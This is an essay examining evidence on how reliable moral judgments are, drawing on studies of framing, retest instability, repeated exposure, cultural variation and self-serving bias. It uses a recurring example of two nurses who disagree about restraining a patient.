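The objection is that a gap between two groups doesn't measure the chance that a randomly chosen person's verdict depends on the frame. An experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table shows why. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron asked people about Nick, who lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Nick and Kathy are strangers in one version, acquaintances in another, and friends in a third. When the strangers version came first, 88% of participants rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers. When the friends version came first, only 66% did.

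Demaree-Cotton concludes that 22% of verdicts depended on the order. That is correct only if everyone who would change goes in the same direction. If some people would go the other way, they partly cancel out in the totals, and more people change than the gap suggests. These are the two extremes that fit the figures:

| How people would answer | All changes go one way | As many as possible go the other way |
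|---|---|---|
| Worse between friends, in both orders | 66% | 54% |
| Not worse between friends, in both orders | 12% | 0% |
| Worse only if strangers come first | 22% | 34% |
| Worse only if friends come first | 0% | 12% |
| **Total who change** | **22%** | **46%** |
| **Highest possible average accuracy** | **89%** | **77%** |

In both columns, the first and third rows add up to 88%, and the first and fourth add up to 66%. So anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could be changing their verdict, and we can't narrow that range from the experiment.

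The last row follows from the one above it. Someone whose judgment changes between the two orders can be right in at most one of them. If a share *c* of people change, then accuracy averaged over both orders is at most 1 − *c*/2, which is 89% when *c* is 22% and 77% when it is 46%. The true accuracy could be far lower, because people whose judgment stays the same may be wrong in both orders.

The 89% ceiling also assumes that the 66% who would say "worse" in both orders and the 12% who never would can both be right. A relativist might accept that. If the question has a single correct answer for everyone, the ceiling is 77%, regardless of how individuals' answers change with the order. That is the average of the 88% who said "worse" in one order and the 66% who said it in the other, assuming "worse" is the correct answer.

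Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the highest estimate of how many verdicts would stay the same that the gaps between frames allow, not a measure of reliability. But a verdict that changes is not wrong under both frames, so if 80% did stay the same, instability alone would still allow an average accuracy of up to 90%. Neither number settles whether intuitions are reliable *enough*, because that depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and an error rate that is harmless in a conversation about trolleys may be unacceptable on a hospital ward.

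### Strength as well as direction

Framing can also affect moral judgment without reversing anyone's verdict. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, grants for the sake of argument that framing rarely changes which intuitions people have, but points out that it may still change how strong those intuitions are. In his example, John and Jane both find it wrong to claim benefits without legal entitlement, and both think the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels the first much more strongly, and Jane the second, so they will probably design very different benefits systems. The manager and the new nurse may likewise agree that tying people up is bad and that broken hips are bad, but they weigh the two differently. If those weights depend on which consideration they heard about first, so will the decision.

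Andow's evidence for this is weaker than his argument. He cites average ratings that differ with the order of the cases, some of them by a lot. In one trolley scenario, the average was 4.08 in one order and 2.68 in the other, on a scale from 1 to 6. Those averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint, so many people may have changed their verdict and not just its strength. Only one of the four scenarios he takes from that study has both averages on the same side, at 3.24 and 2.12.

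He suggests that philosophers could rely only on what their intuitions favour and ignore how strongly. But he doubts that people can do this reliably, because much of the weighing is automatic.

People may be more consistent about what counts as a reason than about what to do. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge will usually agree that killing him counts against it. Andow (2018) tested intuitions of this kind in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* He found too little evidence to defend intuitionism confidently, but enough to put the burden of proof on those who think framing seriously distorts these intuitions. If he is right, the new nurse's sense that the man's distress matters may be more trustworthy than her verdict on the bands.

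### Asking the same people again

Researchers can find out how many people change their judgments by asking each person twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A weakness of such designs is that people who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer to look consistent.

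People's moral judgments also change when the framing stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether an agent should sacrifice one person to save others in each of six dilemmas. About a week later, the same people rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed so that people would be less likely to remember the cases. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly.

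On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint from "should" to "should not" or vice versa. The figure ranged from 8% in the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient to supply organs to five, to 20% in the case of someone who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The reversals were large, covering half the scale on average. By the same reasoning as before, reversals at this rate would cap average accuracy at 93%.

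It is reasonable to change your mind if you have thought of a good reason, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested people a third time. If reasons had produced the changes, the new verdicts should mostly have lasted. Instead, people who had reversed a verdict once were more likely to reverse it again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the cases had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Careless answering could explain some of the rest, since paid volunteers reading about fictional deaths may take less care than a nurse deciding about a patient.

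The instability was spread widely. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, but very few reversed more than two. So it would not help much to find the unstable people and ignore them. Nor does it seem peculiar to lethal dilemmas: Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to general moral statements were about equally stable. (Training in philosophy doesn't obviously help with framing either, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that expertise did not appear to reduce the effects they tested.)

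In the car experiment, the share of people who would answer differently in the other order is probably above the 22% minimum. It would be exactly 22% only if all of them changed their answers in the same direction, which is unlikely if, as the retest results suggest, some people change their answers for no particular reason. The retest does not measure this share directly, though, because it compares answers given a week apart.

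### Smells, moods and conflicting intuitions

One possible reason someone's verdict changes in a week is that their surroundings affect it. Psychologists have tested whether people judge more harshly when they feel incidental disgust, meaning disgust at something unrelated to the case, such as a smelly bin beside the computer. If they do, anyone who judges a hospital ward by how it strikes them could be misled, because hospitals contain many disgusting things that have nothing to do with how staff treat patients. But McDonald and colleagues report that when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled the experiments in 2015, they found a weaker effect than many moral psychologists had claimed.

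So moral judgment doesn't shift with every passing smell. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog accepts that framing effects are real but explains them differently, suggesting that people hold several stable intuitions that contradict one another. The brother may be equally sure that nobody should tie up a confused man and that nobody should let him fall. His verdict depends on which thought the description of the case brings to mind. At least one verdict is still mistaken, but he needs to resolve the conflict between his intuitions, and asking him ten times and averaging his answers won't do that.

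Comparing cases side by side can reveal inconsistencies in moral judgment. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged two acts, killing a person directly to save many others and killing a person indirectly to save only a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged the acts separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged them together, perhaps because the difference in lives saved was then hard to miss. The reversal shows that at least one way of asking gives the wrong ranking, but it doesn't show which one.

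People may be able to repair some of these inconsistencies. *Fallible but improvable: Repeated evaluation reduces moral inconsistency* (2026) tested whether people become more consistent about morally equivalent cases when they judge them again, separately or side by side, with or without a prompt to check their own consistency. But people can become more consistent without becoming correct. The brother could resolve his conflict by deciding that the bands are fine, and be wrong on both days.

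### Errors that never change

Consistency can still help someone choose whom to believe. The manager can describe the same case to the new nurse in two ways, some weeks apart, without relying on his own view of the bands. He could put the same questions to a language model. If the nurse's answers depend on his wording, he has a reason not to defer to her on cases like that one. Nearly all of these experiments used written descriptions, so they test moral intuition more directly than they test what a nurse perceives at the bedside.

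If her answers stay the same, he has learned much less. Andow warns against confusing reliability with consistency, because someone can be wrong every time. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is consistent but inaccurate. The veteran nurse might call the bands routine care regardless of the order, the wording or the week, and score 100% even if she was wrong. If everyone on the ward had learned to see the bands as she does, comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the error either.

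## How habit and culture shape moral perception

The veteran nurse would probably call the restraint bands routine care however the manager phrased the question. Twenty years on the ward may have made her a better judge of physical restraint than anyone else in the building, or they may have stopped her noticing what it does to people. Whole societies raise the same problem, since their members learn from one another what to notice and what to condemn.

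### How training could improve moral sight

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. Practice also changes what they enjoy. Someone who has shared since childhood comes to enjoy sharing and dislike greed, so a greedy act bothers her before she has thought about it. Aristotle advises listening to older and experienced people even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has given them an eye for such things.

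Aristotle saw that practice can make people worse as well as better. People become bad builders by building too, which is why they need a teacher, and he thinks the habits a child forms early make all the difference. His theory therefore predicts that long experience will improve some people's moral perception and worsen others'.

Iris Murdoch's example of a mother-in-law who comes to see her son's wife as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar suggests that adults can retrain their moral perception. Philosophy Break's *Iris Murdoch on the Morality of Attention, and the Hostile Mother-in-Law* notes that the older woman behaves beautifully towards the younger one even while thinking badly of her, so she only has to correct how she sees her. Murdoch calls the remedy attention, a patient effort to look at someone justly and lovingly. It helps that the mother-in-law knows she is jealous, which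 gives her a specific reason to distrust her first impression. She can know this without already knowing what her daughter-in-law is really like.

But Murdoch's mother-in-law might have swapped one distortion for another. A woman who badly wants peace in the family could talk herself into finding her daughter-in-law delightful. Murdoch concedes that some people would say the mother-in-law is deluding herself, but replies that she has in mind a case where it is more accurate to say that love or justice moves the woman. So the story shows that looking again can improve someone's moral perception, but not how often it does.

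McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, makes trained perception central to virtue. On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and this sensitivity is a sort of perceptual capacity. She couldn't write it down as a set of rules, because any rule would eventually give an answer she could see was wrong. The sensitivity isn't a blind habit either. *Perception as Input and as Reason for Action* (2020) quotes his contrast with a lioness defending her cubs, whose behaviour people call courageous only "by courtesy". The lioness acts on instinct, whereas the kind person acts as she does because the situation requires it, and could give that as her reason.

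McDowell adds that moral requirements can "silence" other considerations, an idea that Bakhurst (2022) explores and defends in *Categorical Moral Requirements*. A kind nurse who sees that a patient is frightened doesn't weigh his fear against her wish to finish early. While he is frightened, her wish doesn't count as a reason at all. Decent people often seem to experience such moments this way. But silencing is also a risk if the training was poor. The veteran may have learned to let the danger of a fall silence the man's distress, and to her that would feel just like seeing clearly.

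### Who counts as well trained

Suppose two nurses disagree about what kindness requires, and their manager has to decide which of them is right. If a kind person is someone who sees what kindness requires, and the way to find out what it requires is to ask a kind person, then the manager can't identify the kind nurse without already knowing what kindness requires. Both nurses have had training, but each could say that the other's was defective.

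Aristotle raises a related puzzle about how anyone can become just by doing just acts if only just people do them. He answers that a beginner can do the right thing at someone else's prompting, much as a pupil can produce a grammatical sentence before mastering grammar. This explains how training starts only if there is a teacher who already knows what is just.

McDowell rejects the demand for an outside test. He compares applying moral concepts to continuing a series of numbers by adding two. Nothing beyond people's shared training and sense of what is similar guarantees that they will all continue in the same way after 1,000, yet they can still get sums wrong and find their mistakes. In later work, he borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to repair their ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. In the same way, people can criticise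 any part of their moral outlook by relying on the rest. The veteran already believes that needless suffering is bad, so she can ask whether the bands cause any.

This is a good answer to someone who refuses to trust any moral judgment until all of them are independently proven, since perception and arithmetic would fail that standard too. It helps the manager less. People trained in arithmetic nearly always agree, and when they don't, they can usually find the mistake. His two nurses disagree after training, and each can revise her outlook by its own standards and still disagree with the other. He needs to know what long exposure tends to do to moral judgment, which researchers can at least partly study by experiment.

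### Seeing the same wrong again

Repeated exposure to a wrong makes it seem slightly less wrong. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants of 55 nationalities. Participants read descriptions of wrongdoing, some of which they had already seen, and judged the familiar acts less unethical and less deserving of punishment. This held for several kinds of wrongdoing, including business misconduct and everyday wrongs. Emotion seems to explain much of the effect, because repeated descriptions provoked weaker negative feelings, and the effect disappeared when Effron told people to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion.

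The effect also lasts for at least a day or so outside the laboratory. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 American adults news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, over 15 days. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical these wrongs and some new ones were from 0 to 100. The new wrongs averaged 80.85 and the repeated ones 79.40. Only three participants guessed that the experiment was about how exposure affects moral judgment, so participants are unlikely to have just been giving the researchers the answers they wanted.

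A gap of about one and a half points is small. Pillai and colleagues report a *d*<sub>z</sub> of 0.12, which is the average change within each person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, roughly 55% of people rated the repeated wrongs more leniently and 45% more harshly. In Effron's most comparable laboratory experiments, the gap was about 3 points and *d*<sub>z</sub> was 0.25, which on the same assumption means roughly 60% were more lenient and 40% harsher. Pillai and colleagues say repetition is unlikely to make a wrong seem right, but suspect the effect matters when millions of people read about the same scandal.

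Pillai and colleagues varied the number of views from one to sixteen and found that each extra view lowered ratings less than the one before. Their estimate implies that ratings fall by about 0.55 points every time the number of views doubles. Over twenty years of mealtimes, a nurse might see the same act 8,000 times, which is about 13 doublings, or a fall of 7 points. An act she would have rated 80 in her first week she would now rate 73. This calculation stretches the trend far beyond the sixteen views tested, and the nurse ties the bands herself rather than reading about them. Still, it suggests that repetition of this sort is too weak to make cruelty seem like routine care by itself.

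Other features of the nurse's situation could add to this effect. In the text-message experiment, people also found repeated wrongs less unusual, which explained a smaller part of the change. A nurse who sees every colleague tie the bands has far more reason to think this normal than someone reading a headline, and she may also have a stake in thinking so.

Repetition can also push condemnation up if it shows that other people disapprove. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) ran five experiments in which 3,939 people saw reports of the same wrong from several sources. Hearing about it repeatedly dulled their feelings but also suggested that the act was infamous. With only a few sources, people usually condemned the act less, with drops of 1.87 and 3.09 points in two experiments described in the paper's supplement. When Brady and Effron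 added that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions, people still felt less, but they no longer condemned it less. On the ward, the veteran had twenty years of repetition with no sign of disapproval, because nobody complained about the bands until the new nurse arrived.

How often someone has read about an act doesn't change how wrong it was, so a judgment that shifts with repeated reading shows the same kind of inconsistency that framing effects produce. The earlier judgment isn't necessarily the accurate one, because fresh anger can exaggerate a wrong, and someone who has calmed down may see it in proportion.

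Feeling less about an act doesn't always mean judging it less wrong, either. In *Moral Gain or Decay?*, Lu and Fung (2019) gave 120 people aged 22 to 75 ten stories of acts such as lying and harming. The older participants reported less anger, disgust and contempt, and chose milder punishments, but they judged the acts more wrong. Because the study compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, the older participants may have grown up with stricter standards. Even so, a nurse who no longer feels upset by the bands may still be able to judge that they are wrong if someone asks her.

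### When wrongs become rare

Exposure can also make people stricter. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purplish dots blue. People did the same with faces, calling more of them threatening as the clearly threatening ones became rare.

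In Levari and colleagues' experiment on moral judgment, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to classify the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous study would give participants a plant that supposedly soothes itching but actually causes it. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, that share fell in steps to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals.

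The practical size of this effect is hard to judge. Levari and colleagues report a coefficient of 5.10 in a statistical model (95% confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10), which is clear evidence of a shift but doesn't translate directly into a number of extra rejections per hundred. A later, related experiment, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found that people counted milder symptoms as illness when severe ones became rare, but the effects were small.

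The original result is best known for showing that people couldn't resist the shift, which persisted despite a warning or a cash reward for staying consistent. But Levari and colleagues tried these measures only with the dots, so the result doesn't show that an ethics committee with written criteria would be equally unable to resist it.

One explanation is that people judge each item partly by its rank among the items they have seen recently. When bad proposals disappear, a dubious one ranks closer to the worst and so looks worse. Albrecht and Spektor point out in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that rank can't fully explain the shift, because it appears when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's. This difference suggests that social expectations also play a part. The shift may also involve more than which label people choose. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range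 on category differentiation* reports that the mix of colours people see also changes how similar they find the colours, even when they aren't asked to sort them.

Rarity can make people either more or less willing to report what they are looking for. Those who search scans or baggage for something rare often become more reluctant to report it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes both tendencies and notes that which one appears can depend on whether people are told after each answer if it was correct. Without that feedback, they tend to widen the category, as Levari's participants did. Moral judgments usually get no such feedback, since no one tells the new nurse after each meal whether what she saw was cruel.

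Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that widening a category sometimes makes perfect sense, as with a doctor in an emergency room, presumably because a doctor with no heart attacks to treat should treat sprained ankles. A society that has ended public floggings may likewise be right to pay more attention to bullying at work. But the students had to say whether each study should go ahead, and that doesn't depend on how bad the other proposals are. If a student would have approved a proposal at the start of the session but rejected it late in the session, one of those judgments was wrong.

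These findings cast doubt on both nurses' impressions, though they don't show the manager which nurse is right. Each nurse may be seeing how the bands compare with what she is used to. If the new nurse trained at a hospital where staff almost never restrained anyone, mild restraint may look worse to her than it would to someone from a harsher ward. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, people called fewer of the in-between dots blue, and a ward with a lot of rough handling might affect the veteran in the same way.

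### What differs between societies, and what doesn't

People in the same society are exposed to many of the same things, so habits of moral judgment should differ between societies. Researchers have found clear differences in how much people care about intention. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (Barrett et al., 2016) compared the judgments of 322 people in ten communities. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants heard short stories in which someone did harm on purpose or by accident, for instance by taking another person's bag or poisoning a water supply.

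Barrett and colleagues found that intention affected moral judgments in every community they studied, most in the two Western ones and far less in some others, including the Fijian island of Yasawa. Someone in Los Angeles may find it hard to see taking another person's bag by mistake as wrong at all. The researchers suggest that the strong emphasis on intention in large industrial societies is a fairly recent cultural product, not a fixed feature of human moral judgment.

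A follow-up study, *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies* (McNamara et al., 2019), indicates how culture might shape moral perception. People on Yasawa, who generally avoid speculating about what others are thinking, judged harmful accidents more severely than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first prompted them to think about thoughts rather than actions, they judged the failed attempts more severely. This looks more like a difference in what people habitually attend to, which is moral perception in the wider sense, than a deep disagreement about whether intention matters.

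The largest cross-cultural study is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), which collected about 40 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Visitors chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Overall, they preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern, and the preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern group. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so they don't represent their countries. They also couldn't choose to treat everyone equally, and *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) showed that most people do so when they can. Some of the differences between countries may therefore concern preferences that people would not act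 on if they had that option.

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad and colleagues found the same order of approval for three trolley cases almost everywhere. People were most willing to divert the trolley towards one person and least willing to push a man off a footbridge, though approval rates varied a good deal between countries. Bago and colleagues (2022) tested 45 countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, and in all three groups of countries people objected more to a killing when the killer used his own muscle power. This shared reaction isn't evidence of accuracy, because if it makes no moral difference whether someone pushes a man or drops him through a trapdoor, people everywhere are making the same mistake.

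Agreement is much broader on simple norms. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for judgments about seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping kin and returning favours. They found 962 such judgments, and 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a sign of dominance. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) used software to analyse accounts of a further 196 societies, and again found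 most of the seven corresponding moral values in most societies.

The agreement is impressive, but the norms are very general. Nearly everyone can agree that it is good to help relatives and to defer to superiors, yet disagree about what to do when a superior mistreats a relative. On the ward, both nurses think it is good to keep patients safe and not to frighten them. Knowing that most societies would agree with them doesn't help the manager decide about the bands.

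### The limit that disagreement sets

Disagreement puts a ceiling on how reliable people can be on average, and the ceiling can be worked out without knowing who is right. Take a yes-or-no moral question that has one correct answer for everyone, and let *q* be the share of judges who say yes. If yes is correct, a share 1 − *q* of them are wrong. If no is correct, a share *q* are wrong. So:

average reliability on the question ≤ the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*

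When judges split evenly between two answers, half of them are wrong whichever answer is correct, so on average they are no more accurate than chance.

The ceiling on reliability, meaning the largest share of judgments that could be right, can vary a lot between questions. In Awad and colleagues' study of 42 countries, the average approval rate across countries was about 81% for diverting a trolley towards one person to save five, and 51% for pushing a man off a footbridge to save them. In a third case, where the trolley would loop back and kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it, 72% approved. These majorities are the ceilings for the three cases, and they average 68%. Philosophers designed the cases to be difficult, so this average is weak evidence about everyday judgments. A similar calculation for the 961 out of 962 judgments that Curry and colleagues counted would give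 a ceiling of 99.9%.

Disagreement limits how reliable moral judges can be on average, but their actual reliability may be lower, since people who all agree can still all be wrong. The limit also doesn't apply to each person separately. Suppose a tenth of the judges are always right and the others toss a coin. On average, the judges will be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, even though some of them are never wrong. Disagreement is therefore compatible with some people perceiving moral matters very well. It does make those people harder to identify, because on any one question about half of the coin-tossers will give the same answer as they do.

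### Ways around the limit

The calculation assumes that the judges are answering the same question, and that one answer is correct for everyone. They might be answering different questions if they disagree about the facts. If the veteran thinks the bands prevent broken hips and the new nurse thinks they don't, they could still agree completely about morality. Information about the bands would then settle their disagreement, which would show nothing about how well either of them perceives wrongs.

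Some moral disagreements surely rest on disagreements about the facts, but others appear to survive agreement about them. The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for an example while living among the Hopi in Arizona in the 1940s. Hopi children sometimes tied a string to a bird and played with it so roughly that it soon died, and the adults didn't object. Brandt asked whether they believed that birds feel no pain, or that some reward made up for it, and found neither belief. He concluded, with some caution, that they simply disagreed with many other Americans about the treatment of animals. However, it is difficult to rule out every relevant difference in belief, and an outsider may easily miss one.

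People can also be judging different circumstances. Tying a man to his chair might be wrong on a ward with six nurses and excusable on a ward with one, so people from the two wards could give opposite verdicts and both be correct. The communities in Barrett's study heard much the same stories, but they may have imagined them in different settings. Accidentally spoiling the only well for miles is still a disaster, and people who live with that danger have good reason to expect more care. This probably explains some of the variation. It is a weaker explanation for the trolley cases, because people within the same country still disagree about them even though the cases specify who will die under each option.

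Relativism goes further and denies that one answer is correct for everyone, so the people of Yasawa and those of Los Angeles could both be right nearly all the time. The ceiling would then apply only among people who share a standard. Because such people also disagree, as the two nurses may, relativism about cultures only raises the ceiling, whereas relativism about individuals could remove it.

Relativism creates a problem for anyone who wants to base moral authority on reliability. The more it protects people's reliability from disagreement, the fewer other people have grounds to defer to them. Suppose the new nurse is right 95% of the time by the standards of her culture. That gives someone from a culture with different standards no reason to accept what she says about the bands, because it shows only that she is reliable about her own culture's standards.

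### Unable to see, or unwilling to look

Aristotle thought that a good upbringing teaches people to recognize what is right, but he also argued that some people are slaves by nature. If he couldn't see that this was wrong, then even the best training available to him didn't enable him to recognize one of the greatest wrongs in his society.

In *Is Virtue Possible?* (1982), the philosopher Michael Slote argues that the ancient Greeks were unable to see what virtue required of them with regard to slavery, because nearly everything around them made it seem normal. If so, even Greeks who tried hard to be good could not have been, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing. A culture could therefore limit how well its members can perceive what is right.

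In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), Michele Moody-Adams replies that Slote has mistaken unwillingness for inability. Affected ignorance is a refusal to find out what one could and should know. It can be as simple as telling a subordinate to spare you the details, or never asking whether a familiar practice might be wrong. She thinks this explains much of what people attribute to culture. Cultural practices survive only because particular people keep them going, often while benefiting from them. That most slaveholders never questioned slavery doesn't show that they couldn't have.

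The Greek evidence gives her some support. Aristotle reports in the *Politics* that some people considered slavery contrary to nature and unjust because it rests on force. Free Greeks also knew that slavery was terrible for the enslaved, since they dreaded being enslaved themselves if they lost a war. They had most of what they needed to see that slavery was wrong, and Aristotle also knew the argument against it.

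But a culture may contain the materials for moral criticism without all its members being able to use them. *Cultural Membership and Moral Responsibility* (Levy 2003) defends the view that culture can excuse wrongdoing. People look for errors where they have reason to suspect them, and someone whose whole society treats a belief as obvious may have no such reason. Few people today, for example, spend much time checking whether it is wrong to own a houseplant. The few Greek critics show that criticism was possible for them, but it may not have been possible for a farmer who never met one.

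A whole society seems unlikely to be strictly unable to see a wrong, since its critics grew up in it too and later abolitionists changed the minds of many people raised with slavery. More plausibly, culture makes a wrong harder to see, to varying degrees. In the Yasawa experiment, a mild case, prompting people to think about thoughts was enough to change their verdicts, but slaveholders had much more to lose by changing theirs.

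The same distinction could be tested on the ward. Suppose the new nurse says "watch his hands" to the veteran. If the veteran watches through a whole meal and honestly sees only a man fidgeting, Slote's description fits her better. If she says she is too busy to look, Moody-Adams's description fits her better. The difference would affect how much anyone should blame the veteran, but in neither case would her twenty years of experience be a good reason for the manager to take her word that the bands are harmless.

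## How self-interest and power distort moral judgment

The veteran nurse has a stake in whether the bands are cruel, because if they are, she has been cruel at mealtimes for twenty years. The manager has a stake too, because without the bands he would need staff he doesn't have. These stakes can distort their judgment even if neither is lying, since people who want a verdict to be true can reason sincerely and end up believing it.

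### Taking sides changes what seems fair

In most disputes it is hard to tell whether people hold a view because it suits their side or chose their side because they held the view. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, avoided this problem by assigning sides at random. Participants played either a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision or the driver being sued. As Landeo (2014) describes the procedure in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, both parties read the same witness statements, police reports and maps, and knew that the other had read them too. Each privately wrote down what settlement would be fair and what they thought a judge had awarded on the same evidence. They earned a bonus if their guess was within $5,000 of the judge's figure, which was $30,560. They then had half an hour to agree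 on a settlement, and legal fees increased every five minutes until they did.

The same researchers had used this case in 1993, with 160 students. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that plaintiffs in that experiment predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and their estimate of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. The second gap is more than half of the judge's award. Pairs whose figures were further apart were more likely to end without a deal, but this might be because stubborn people both overrate their case and refuse to settle.

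The 1995 experiment dealt with this problem by varying when people learned their side. Some pairs knew it before they opened the file. Their predictions of the award differed by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of these pairs failed to settle. The other pairs learned their side only after they had read everything and written down their predictions. Those predictions differed by about $7,000, presumably by chance, since nobody yet knew which side to favour, and only 6% of these pairs failed to settle.

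The settlement rates are more informative, because nearly everyone in the second group reached a deal even though they still had half an hour, and a financial reason, to talk themselves into their side's view of the case. So the bias seems to arise mostly while people are reading and deciding which facts are important. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) gives the hypothesis behind the design, that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with results largely in line with the original.

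The same bias appears in simpler judgments of fairness. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a study in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Participants who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours, but when the other person had worked the ten hours, they thought $30.29 was fair. The paper also describes a study of a rough football match between Princeton and Dartmouth, in which each team's supporters saw fewer fouls by their own side than the opposing supporters did. Seeing fouls is closer to moral perception than judging a settlement figure is, though the students were not randomly assigned to their universities.

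In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) report a similar bias outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Practising lawyers also predict outcomes that favour their own side. Spamann (2024) notes that the evidence from lawyers is weaker than the experimental evidence because lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

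### What reduces the bias

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report that people who had heard about it expected their opponent to show it but thought they were immune. Asking people to be impartial does little better. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated a case of alleged cheating for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgments still leaned towards the side they worked for. Engel and Glockner also offered student participants 100 euros for accurately predicting a court's ruling, but this didn't help either.

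A more specific instruction worked much better, at least at first. Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the motorcycle case, and asked about half to list the weaknesses in their own side's case beforehand. In the pairs who made no list, plaintiffs predicted awards $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the pairs who made one, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle.

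Later evidence is less encouraging about fairness. Stark and Milyavsky gave a version of the case to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side. Listing weaknesses again reduced the bias in what they expected the judge to award, but the bias in what they considered fair persisted. One possible reason is that a prediction will eventually be checked against the actual award, so a person who notices a weakness has to lower the figure. They don't have to make the same adjustment to their view of what the motorcyclist deserves. Stark and Milyavsky also report that the technique failed when tried with practising lawyers on real cases, perhaps because those lawyers had more at stake in the outcome.

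If this carries over to the ward, asking the veteran to list the reasons against the bands may improve her estimate of how many falls they prevent without changing her view that they are kind. The manager would still have to decide how far to discount that view because she has a stake in it. He can't settle this by asking her whether she is being objective, because she would probably say yes whether or not she was.

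### Not wanting to know

Self-interest can also keep people from learning the facts they would need to judge. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had participants choose between two payments for themselves and an anonymous stranger. Option A always paid the chooser a dollar more. What it paid the stranger depended on which of two versions of the game they were playing:

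| | Chooser receives | Stranger receives, version 1 | Stranger receives, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **Option B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In version 1 of the game, choosing B meant giving up a dollar so that a stranger would get four more. When people knew they were playing this version, 74% chose B. Other participants knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but they could click a button to find out for free which one they had. About 44% of them didn't click. Among everyone who had the button, only 38% of those playing version 1 chose B.

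The samples were small, but the finding has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) pooled 22 studies with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40% chose not to learn how their decision would affect someone else. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when they received the information automatically than when they could avoid it.

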